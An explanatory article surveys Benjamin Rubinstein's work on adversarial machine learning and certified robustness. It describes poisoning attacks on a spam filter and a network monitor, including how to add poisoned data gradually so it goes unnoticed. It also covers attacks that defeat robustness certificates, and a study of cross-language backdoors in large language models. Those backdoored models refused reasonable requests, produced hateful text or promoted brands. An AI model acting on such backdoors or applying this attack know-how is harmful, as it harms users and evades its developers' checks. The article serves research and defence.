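# Benjamin Rubinstein on adversarial machine learning, certified robustness and privacy

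## Rubinstein's career and the study of attacks on machine learning

Benjamin Rubinstein is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. He works mostly on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can manipulate programs that learn rules from data, and how to design programs that withstand such attacks. He also works on privacy, where the attacker wants to find out about the people in the data. Nearly all of his research is joint work.

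He earned his first degrees at Melbourne and a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. He then worked in industry. ACEMS's short first-person biography, *Professor Ben Rubinstein*, lists the US research divisions of Microsoft, Google, Intel and Yahoo!, and a brief period at IBM Research Australia. At Microsoft he built software that matches records referring to the same thing, for the Bing search engine and the Xbox 360. He joined the University of Melbourne in 2013 and later belonged to the team that re-identified people in a release of Australian Medicare data. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Ben Rubinstein* gives his current post as Deputy Dean, Research, in the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology. *Nominee Director Prof. Ben Rubinstein*, from the Australian research centre Building 4.0 CRC, adds the title Professor in AI Safety.

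### Classifiers, evasion and poisoning

Much of the early work concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Developers collect examples whose correct class they know and describe each one by a list of numbers called features, such as a 1 for each word an email contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. In training, a learning algorithm picks a sorting rule to fit these examples, so the developers do not write the rule by hand. The classifier then applies the rule to new inputs.

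The procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that new inputs follow the same statistical pattern as the training examples. An attacker who controls some of the data can violate this assumption. The 2011 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph, Rubinstein and two colleagues, treats such violations as the basic weakness of learning algorithms.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by misspelling the words it penalises. When a slight alteration changes the model's output, researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or changes examples in the training data, which causes the learning algorithm to produce a bad rule. That rule can affect inputs the attacker never touched, such as other people's mail.

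Whether a system is secure depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Huang and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. It is more reasonable to expect the training data to stay secret, since organisations often protect it separately. An attacker who knew the algorithm, the features and all the data could rebuild the classifier exactly, but planning only for that case may be too pessimistic. What the attacker can change varies by application. A spammer fully controls a few emails, while someone who adds traffic to a shared network can shift many measurements, each by a limited amount.

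### A classification of attacks

The Berkeley group published a first classification of attacks in 2006, before Rubinstein was a co-author, in a paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* The 2011 survey keeps its three questions and adds privacy to the list of harms. Applied to a spam filter, the categories look like this:

| Question | Category | Meaning for a spam filter |
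|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker influence? | Causative | The attacker changes the training data and, through it, the filter |
| | Exploratory | The attacker leaves training alone and sends messages to the finished filter, perhaps watching its decisions |
| What harm results? | Integrity | Spam passes as legitimate mail |
| | Availability | The filter makes so many errors that it becomes unusable |
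| | Privacy | The attacker extracts confidential information about the training mail or the users |
| How specific is the aim? | Targeted | The attacker cares about one message or a few |
| | Indiscriminate | Any message from a broad class will do |

Causative attacks are poisoning attacks, and evasion is the most studied kind of exploratory attack. The third question admits of degrees.

Huang and colleagues also describe the contest as a game. The defender moves first and chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, then picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the classifier will later operate on. The algorithm learns its rule, and the players compare the rule's predictions with the true labels. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone. This order of moves is hard on the defender, because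 the defence has to work even if the attacker knows it.

### The poisoned spam filter

Spammers in the 2000s mostly used exploratory integrity attacks, disguising a message so that it reached the inbox. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues instead tried a causative availability attack, which poisons the filter so that it blocks legitimate mail, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They suggested that a spammer might use it to make people lose so much real email that they switch the filter off and see the advertisements again, or that a company bidding for a contract might use it to block its rivals' bids.

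The target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score of a word = (share of spam containing it) ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The spam filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one overall score. With the default settings, it classifies a message scoring 0.15 or below as legitimate and one scoring above 0.9 as spam. It labels anything in between "unsure", which the authors consider nearly as bad for legitimate mail as a spam label.

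Their threat model gives the attacker fairly modest powers. The attacker can send emails that the filter will later train on, and can write anything in the body but does not control the headers. These emails are spam, and the filter always learns them as spam, so the attacker needs no false labels and no access to the victim's computer.

In the dictionary attack, the emails contain a very long list of ordinary words. An example using the formula shows why this works. In a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, means the word occurs in 2% of the spam and 0.1% of the legitimate mail, which raises its score to about 0.95. The score of a common word, found in 40% of legitimate mail and 20% of spam, rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Any particular rare word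 is unlikely to appear in the next email, but that email will probably contain several rare words, and the attack has raised the scores of all of them.

The researchers tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the Enron corpus, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. A second used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. In his 2010 dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein puts the figure for a 1% dictionary attack at 40%.

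Nelson and colleagues note that the 1% figure counts messages, and that the attack messages are very long. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original mailbox. A defender who looked at message size might well notice the attack, although Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to that.

They also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker wants to block one particular email and guesses some of its words. With 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 target emails, so that percentage is rough.

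The two attacks differ only in how specific they are, and that difference determined whether the main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, worked. The defence trains a small filter with and without each candidate email and discards the email if including it sharply lowers accuracy. In a preliminary experiment it caught every dictionary attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not tell focused attack emails from harmless ones, because a focused attack targets a future message that is not in the data used for the check. In later figures from Huang and colleagues, screening a training set of 1,000 messages also lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95%, while raising the share for spam from 80% to 87%.

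A second defence reset the filter's two thresholds from the data. Under attack, the filter no longer sent legitimate mail to the spam folder, but it marked almost all the spam as "unsure".

### Poisoning a network monitor, and the cost of evasion

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a causative integrity attack, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the detector misses later attacks. The detector monitored a backbone network and used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the main directions in which data vary, to learn what normal traffic looks like. An attacker who planned to flood one route could add irregular junk traffic along it during training, so that large swings there came to look normal. Raising average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. Adding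 the junk traffic in slowly growing amounts over several weeks of retraining made the poisoning harder to notice. The Antidote defence replaces variance, which a few extreme values can distort, with a measure of spread based on medians, and sets the alarm threshold in a similarly robust way.

The group took a more mathematical approach to evasion. They studied how many probes an attacker must send to a classifier, seeing its answer to each, to find a version of a blocked input that passes and has changed almost as little as possible. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had posed the problem in 2005 and solved it for linear classifiers by reconstructing the boundary between the classes. Rubinstein and his co-authors extended it to classifiers in which either the blocked or the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

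The number of probes an attacker needs depends on the norm, the way of measuring the size of a change. If the blocked region is convex and the norm adds up the changes to all the features, the number of probes grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the norm is straight-line distance, a good approximation can require exponentially many probes. When the permitted region is convex instead, a polynomial number is enough for both norms. The attacker can get past the boundary without reconstructing all of it, and reconstruction can take far more probes.

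Huang and colleagues qualify the exponential result in two ways. A real spammer needs only a good enough message, not a nearly optimal one, which may make evasion easier in practice. But the spammer also has to write actual emails, and turning a desired list of features back into an email can be hard. In 2011 they knew of no proven defence against evasion. Robustness certificates, which prove that no change below a stated size alters a model's prediction on a given input, were a later response to that gap.

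### The book

Four of the survey's five authors expanded this material into a textbook of the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019). The first part sets out the classification and the game. The second covers poisoning. It analyzes a simple anomaly detector mathematically, then presents the spam filter and the network monitor as case studies. The third covers exploratory attacks, including the evasion problem and privacy-preserving versions of the support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The last part lists open problems.

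There is little evidence of how the book was received. Cambridge University Press (2019) prints two favourable comments and counts 31 citations. Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory writes that practitioners tend not to know how easily adversaries can manipulate adaptive systems, and praises the book for showing how serious the problem is. Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari calls the book timely. The publisher chose both endorsements, and the authors thank Roli in their acknowledgments, so neither is an independent review. Lippmann also mentions the book's analysis of weaknesses in deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI, but no chapter or section title refers to these networks, and the main case studies concern older methods.

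### The same categories for language models

The categories carry over reasonably well to newer systems. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Rubinstein co-authored and which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, studied backdoors in large language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a certain signal. The paper examined whether poisoning the data for one or two languages would affect a model's answers in other languages, whose data had not been poisoned.

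The backdoor carried over to other languages, and across several scenarios it worked more than 90% of the time in more than seven of the twelve languages tested. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, it spread to 26 languages, with an average success rate of 99%. More capable models were more susceptible, and the defences the authors tried did not stop the attack. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The worry is that developers check data in widely spoken languages more closely, and a weakness introduced through a neglected language can affect everyone who uses the model.

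In the 2011 taxonomy, this is a causative attack that also needs a move after training, because somebody has to supply the signal. The game already allows for both. The categories of harm fit less well, because they describe a detector that lets bad things through or blocks good ones, whereas the backdoored models produced hateful text, refused reasonable requests or promoted a brand. Unjustified refusals resemble an availability attack, but an unwanted advertisement is hard to classify as a false negative.

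### Testing tools and "AI safety"

In the mid-2010s Rubinstein received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's record of the grant, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), gives the recommended amount as $98,532 and the aim as usable software for finding vulnerabilities in learning systems.

In an interview for *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016), Rubinstein compared the software to someone who walks around a castle looking for holes in the walls and places where the moat is too shallow, but who would not supply a new castle. He thought attackers had a lasting advantage because an attacker "only needs to succeed at one point", while the defender has to succeed everywhere. He also worried that existing testing methods were too theoretical. They required difficult mathematics that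 a researcher might redo for each new system, but that security staff had no time for.

The technical plan addressed that complaint. It treated an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker changes the input or the training data step by step, in whatever direction helps most, within the limits of the threat model. Finding that direction normally takes calculus specific to each model. Automatic differentiation would spare users this work by computing the derivatives from a program's own code. As a demonstration, Rubinstein's group altered a photograph of one face so that a recognition system matched it to another.

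A tool like this can show that a system is weak. But by Rubinstein's own account of the attacker's advantage, a search that finds no weakness does not show that none exists. His later work on robustness certificates aims at that stronger assurance, though in 2025 he and his co-authors argued that certificates do not yet make a model secure.

The institute counted the project as AI safety research, and the title of Rubinstein's professorship now includes the same phrase. The best available guide to what he means by it is his Building 4.0 CRC biography, which describes his subject as machine learning, "particularly security and privacy implications of AI". On that reading, a safe system keeps working properly and keeps its data confidential when somebody is trying to subvert it. Other researchers use "AI safety" more broadly, to include the risk that a capable system causes serious harm without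 an attacker. Neither that biography nor Kumar's profile contains a statement by Rubinstein on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation.

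## How a robustness certificate is proved

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction on a particular input stays the same for every altered version of that input within a stated distance, called the certified radius. In symbols, a classifier f has a certificate of radius r at input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x. The proof covers even alterations nobody has tried, but only for that input. Another input to the same model may have a smaller certified radius or no certificate.

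A defence that has only survived known attacks offers much less assurance than a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, name adversarial training as the most successful defence of this kind. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the training data. A failed attack on the finished model does not prove it safe, and such defences have a poor track record. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference months before it took place, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards.

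### Soundness and completeness

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius within which the prediction can change. It is complete if it also certifies every radius within which the prediction cannot change. A linear classifier with two classes allows both. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Its exact radius in straight-line distance is

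|w·x + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. A change of length d can move the total by at most d × ||w||, and an attacker achieves that maximum by heading straight for the boundary. With weights (3, 4), b = −10 and the input (4, 2), the total is 10 and ||w|| is 5, so the radius is 2. A method that certified only 1.5 here would be sound but incomplete, and one that certified 2.5 would be unsound.

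Neural networks have far more complicated boundaries. Exact methods, which are sound and complete, use logic solvers or integer programming to determine whether any change to the input within the radius alters the prediction. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes.

Conservative methods are incomplete. They either certify the radius or give no answer, and they may give no answer even when the input is safe. Interval bound propagation, for example, replaces each input number with a range and computes the range of possible values at every layer. It certifies the input if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges tend to be too wide. Subtracting a number from itself always gives 0, but if the number lies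 between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

Some certificates also rely on random samples, so they hold only with high probability. The user chooses the permitted chance of error, often 0.1%. Certificates from randomized smoothing are both conservative and high-probability. Papers differ on which methods they call exact. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which Rubinstein co-authored, calls interval bound propagation "exact" because it involves no sampling, whereas Cohen and colleagues class such methods as conservative.

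### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing model, the base classifier, into a new one called the smoothed classifier. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first used it to prove robustness, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone. For an image, the procedure works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ.
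2. Run the base classifier on every copy and count its answers as votes. The class with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's prediction.
3. Use the counts to calculate E₀, a lower bound on the winning class's true vote share, and E₁, an upper bound on the runner-up's. The true share is the one that an unlimited number of copies would give.
4. Compute the certified radius:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁))

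Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into z, a number of standard deviations. About 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two bounds are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With bounds of 0.6 and 0.4, the radius would be only about 0.13.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed votes. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input a distance d. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning class loses votes fastest if the base classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the move. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(E₀) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(E₀). With the numbers above, that limit is again 0.64. Any other base classifier with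 the same votes leaves the winner with at least this share, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works internally.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still give a different answer after a tiny change to the input, so anyone who deploys it without the voting step loses the guarantee.

Large radii need many copies, because a sample cannot prove that all possible copies would agree. If all 100 copies in a sample agree, the lower bound on the winning share at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and a fresh 100,000 to bound its share. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, their procedure abstains.

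### Borrowing from nearby certificates

The formula gives the best possible radius for someone who knows only the votes at the input itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, tried to improve on it by also using the votes at nearby points. A certificate in straight-line distance covers a ball around a point. If the ball around a neighbour completely encloses the ball around the input, the prediction is constant throughout the larger ball, and the input's radius becomes

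r′ = r₂ − (distance from the input to the neighbour)

where r₂ is the neighbour's radius. Suppose sampling gives a radius of 0.64 at the input and 0.90 at a point 0.2 away. The input's radius then rises to 0.70. The method searches for a good neighbour by moving step by step in the direction that increases r′. One refinement adds a third ball on the opposite side of the input. Another uses the fact that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so that parts of a ball may lie outside the set of possible images.

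On Tiny-Imagenet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the method enlarged the certificate for more than 80% of images, by 5% on average. With 1,000 noisy copies, the standard certificate took 0.12 seconds per image to compute, while the new variants took between 1.1 and 8 seconds because of the search.

Part of this gain is open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues cite a later theorem about smoothed classifiers which implies that, with exact vote shares, a neighbour's radius can never exceed the input's radius by more than the distance between them, so r′ can never exceed the original radius. Any gain from a single enclosing ball must therefore come from sampling. A radius estimated from 1,000 copies is usually smaller than the true one, and a neighbour's estimate may fall short by less. The algorithm as printed tries many neighbours and keeps the largest result without tightening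 the confidence level for each extra try, so the real chance of a false certificate may be higher than the nominal one. The limits on pixel values do add new information and can produce a genuine gain.

### Certificates for programs and text

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for a computer program or a sentence, since adding 0.3 to a byte does not produce a byte. Comparing files position by position is also misleading, because inserting one byte near the start shifts everything after it and makes almost the whole file look changed. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, is a better measure of change for such data.

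RS-Del, the method developed by Huang, Marchant and colleagues, deletes each element of the sequence independently with probability p, then takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. Although the method only deletes elements, its certificates cover deletions, insertions and substitutions.

Take the sequence A B C D, and suppose an attacker changes it to A B X D. Whenever the random deletion removes the third element, the original and the attacked sequence leave identical copies, such as A B D or just B. The base classifier must give identical answers to identical copies. Votes can therefore differ only when the third element survives, which happens with probability 1 − p. The same reasoning works if the attacker inserts an X, since deleting the X restores the match. If the winning class had vote share μ before the attack, then after r edits its share is at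 least

μ − 1 + pʳ

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the guaranteed share is 0.85 after one edit and 0.54 after five. After six it drops to 0.48, below a majority, so the certified radius is five edits. In practice, as with Gaussian noise, the method replaces μ with a lower bound estimated by sampling.

The main test used MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs and classifies them as malicious or benign. RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that 91% of test files received a correct prediction that no combination of 128 byte edits could change. RS-Del needed a few thousand runs of the model per file, while checking every possible edit would require more than 10³⁰⁸. Huang, Marchant and colleagues also ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules on a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer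 than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a smaller change than the certificate covers.

Even so, 128 bytes is a very small part of a program. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. It could not have been much larger, because under the formula even a unanimous vote at that rate certifies only 138 edits. By moving the decision threshold, the researchers raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. This weakened the certificates for benign files, which attackers have little reason to disguise.

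A single deletion rate works poorly for some inputs. Removing 90% of a 20-word review leaves two words, while a 1,000-word article would still be recognisable after losing an even larger share. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate rise with length. For long texts the rate is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of words and k is roughly the number that should remain. Short texts get a minimum rate. With k = 23, a 460-word review loses 95% of its words on average. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k in each group. The proof is harder than for RS-Del because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate.

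The paper reports an improvement of up to "30 orders of magnitude" in the number of different texts within the certified radius of the median test example. Each additional permitted edit multiplies that number by several million, because the attacker can choose a position and a word from a large vocabulary, so the count grows much faster than the radius. On spam detection, the count rose from about 10³⁹ with a fixed deletion rate to 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+, while the average radius rose from 5 word edits to 12. (The paper's main results table mixes up some dataset names, so these figures follow its separate table of deletion rates.) The gain was similar for detecting unreliable news. On film reviews the median count fell slightly, and on Yelp reviews it was zero.

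### Certificates against poisoned training data

The certificates described so far cover evasion attacks. A certificate against poisoning states how many training examples an attacker may add, remove or change without altering the model's prediction on a given input. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) produced such certificates for individual predictions. They rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of an analysis. If no single record can change the trained model much, a small number of malicious records cannot either.

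*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to systems that choose a series of actions. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of earlier behaviour without practising in the environment. Developers use it where practice would be dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare. They often rely on recordings that others collected, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the data. The paper considers an attacker who corrupts whole recorded games during collection and one who alters individual steps afterwards.

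The defence trains 50 policies on the data and adds calibrated noise to the updates during training. This supports two certificates. One concerns a single situation in the game: the policies vote on the next action, and the certificate gives the number of poisoned recordings that cannot change the winner. The other sets a floor under the average total reward. In its simpler form,

reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (reward without poisoning − bδ)

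Here b is the highest possible reward, and ε and δ measure how much the training process can respond to the permitted number of changes. Both grow with that number. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.5, the policy keeps at least 61% of its expected reward. To estimate the reward without poisoning, the researchers played 500 games, ten with each policy.

In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the defence guaranteed at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the recorded games poisoned. In Breakout, the figure was 2.05%. The paper compares these figures with about 0.008% for COPA, an earlier method that trains policies on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. The comparison is hard to interpret because COPA certifies the reward of particular shortened games instead of a policy's average, and because 0.008% of the 976 Freeway recordings would be less than one recording.

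The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison with COPA. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, and at similar rewards, the new method tolerated an average of 58.7 poisoned recordings in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. The advantage was much smaller in Breakout, where the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. Unlike COPA, the new method also handles random environments and continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint.

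*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) continues this research by addressing backdoors, and cites *Enhancing the Antidote* among the earlier methods.

### What certification costs

Noise and deletion destroy information the model could have used, so larger radii generally mean lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

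| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images classified correctly and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is small. It lets an attacker change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 3% of their range each.

The other methods show the same trade-off. On one malware dataset, RS-Del lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% at a 99.5% deletion rate, and to 83.7% at a 99.9% rate. On a second dataset, a 99% rate already reduced accuracy to 86.9%. In Breakout, the strongest noise cut the average reward from 385 to 268 with one learning algorithm and from 389 to 103 with the other. Developers also have to train the base model on noisy or shortened inputs, because a conventionally trained model usually performs poorly on them.

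The second drawback is computing time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, so an operator can certify selected inputs and use the faster procedure for the rest. Because the copies are independent, many processors can share the work.

Computing time also largely determines which models can be certified. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interval bound propagation and its relatives remained infeasible for complex architectures or inputs containing very many numbers, because they take more time and memory as the model grows. Smoothing avoids this built-in limit because it uses only the model's outputs, but it requires thousands of them. AdaptDel used 5,000 per text, which took roughly two to four seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Its base model was RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language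 model with about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues mention large language models as a possible use but did not test one.

All the smoothing certificates described here depend on a vote among a fixed set of classes or actions, but a chatbot writes free text and may word its answer differently for each copy of a prompt. To certify a chatbot, developers would first have to sort its answers into categories, such as compliance and refusal, and the certificate would cover only the category. At AdaptDel's sample sizes, they would also have to generate 5,000 answers to certify a single prompt.

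## What a robustness certificate does not guarantee

In July 2025, Cullen and colleagues presented a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They dispute the step from a valid proof to a secure system. Their argument has five main premises:

1. A certificate shows that the prediction stays constant near an input. The prediction may still be wrong, and an attacker may already have altered the input.
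2. A certificate covers changes measured in one norm, while attackers can choose other kinds of change.
3. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers.
4. A published certificate helps an attacker search for adversarial examples.
5. Users are likely to hear "guaranteed robustness" as a promise of security.

The premises about wrong predictions and norms are mathematical facts, so the dispute is over how much they matter. The premise about users is a claim about human behaviour and has the least evidence.

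### A certified prediction can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier in which one class gets a 0.75 share of the votes whatever the input. With two classes and a noise level σ of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. All these certificates are valid, because the prediction never changes. But if the two classes are equally common, the classifier is wrong half the time, and its mistakes have the same certified radius as its correct answers.

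An attacker can take advantage of this, as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). They altered images so that a person would still recognise them but the model would misclassify them with a large certified radius. The changes were large but smooth, with limited shifts in colour, so they looked much like a difference in lighting. They called these certificates "spoofed". Each certificate is technically correct, since the model gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified region.

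On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65 at a noise level of 0.5, and the originals had 0.47. An operator who took a large radius as a sign of a correct answer would have trusted the altered images more. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where the averages at the same noise level were 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for originals. The 2025 position paper does not cite this earlier result.

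Spoofing requires a change larger than the certified radius. If an image and its altered version receive different predictions, their certified regions cannot overlap, so the distance between the two images must exceed the sum of their radii. The two average radii for CIFAR-10 add up to 1.12. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each by only about 2% of its range.

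Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already addressed part of this premise. If an attacker can change an input by at most r, and the system certifies the input it receives to radius r, then the original input lies inside the certified region and the model would have given it the same class. An operator can therefore certify every input on arrival and reject those that fail. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call this the standard use of a certificate.

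The reply works only if the attacker stays within r, and the spoofing attack goes beyond it. The reply also doesn't correct a prediction that was wrong before the attack. Developers usually address correctness with certified accuracy, which excludes wrong predictions. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if inputs from different classes are far enough apart, a model's accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least its certified accuracy. The constant classifier's certified accuracy on two equally common classes would be 50%, which is no better than chance.

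Certifying every input on arrival with smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues devised a test that needs 51 model runs per input instead of 2,000, including the runs that choose the predicted class, but its guarantee holds only on average. In their ImageNet experiment, they set a 5% limit on the expected share of inputs that the test would approve even though an attack had changed the prediction. The test certified 56% of photographs at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

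Mangal and colleagues prefer methods based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes. Developers can compute the constant in advance, which makes each later check quick. But they point out that an attacker can deliberately make inputs fail the check, which is an availability attack in the terms of the 2011 survey.

### A certificate covers one norm

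A radius in one norm implies a radius in another, but the implied radius can be very small. If an attacker changes each of n numbers by t, the straight-line length of the whole change is t × √n. A certificate of radius r in straight-line distance (l2) therefore guarantees a radius of only

r ÷ √n

in the l-infinity norm, which limits the largest change to any one number. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 0.009 per number. On a scale from 0 to 1 with the usual 256 brightness levels, that is a little over two levels. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked networks whose developers had trained them for certificates of up to eight levels. Covering eight levels by conversion would take an l2 radius of 1.74.

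The problem gets worse as images get larger. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of only a third of one brightness level in each, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Converting in the other direction also loses a great deal. An l-infinity radius of 0.03 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.03, because the attacker might put the entire change into a single number.

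These conversions give the worst case, so a model may well withstand larger changes in the second norm, but the original certificate does not prove this. Some changes that a person would barely notice, such as rotating a photograph slightly, are large in all the usual norms.

Mangal and colleagues defend norm-based certificates as a foundation for other kinds. To cover rotations, for instance, researchers can limit the angle instead of the pixel values and use similar mathematics. RS-Del similarly replaced pixel distances with edit distance. Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once.

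These are good reasons to keep studying norms, and Mangal and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-limited changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. But an operator still has to ask whether real attackers would limit themselves to changes that are small under the chosen norm. If they can rotate the image, a certificate that only covers changes within a small straight-line distance offers little protection.

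### Rounding can invalidate a certificate

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the results of calculations. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. A computed radius may therefore be slightly larger than the true one, which leaves a thin layer between the two where the certificate is false. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched that layer for adversarial examples.

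They used two threat models, because a computer also rounds when it measures the attacker's change. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the change appears to fit within the certified radius when ordinary software measures it. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper limit on the true size must fit. The theory allows no successes in any row of this table:

| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
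|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Small neural network for digits, checked by integer programming | 15.83% | not tested |
| Smaller neural network for two digits, checked by the β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |

The violations can be tiny. One image of a handwritten 1 had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, but a change of size 333.6087764918924 made the classifier label it a 0. An attacker gains nothing useful from a difference in the thirteenth decimal place, though the example disproves the guarantee as stated.

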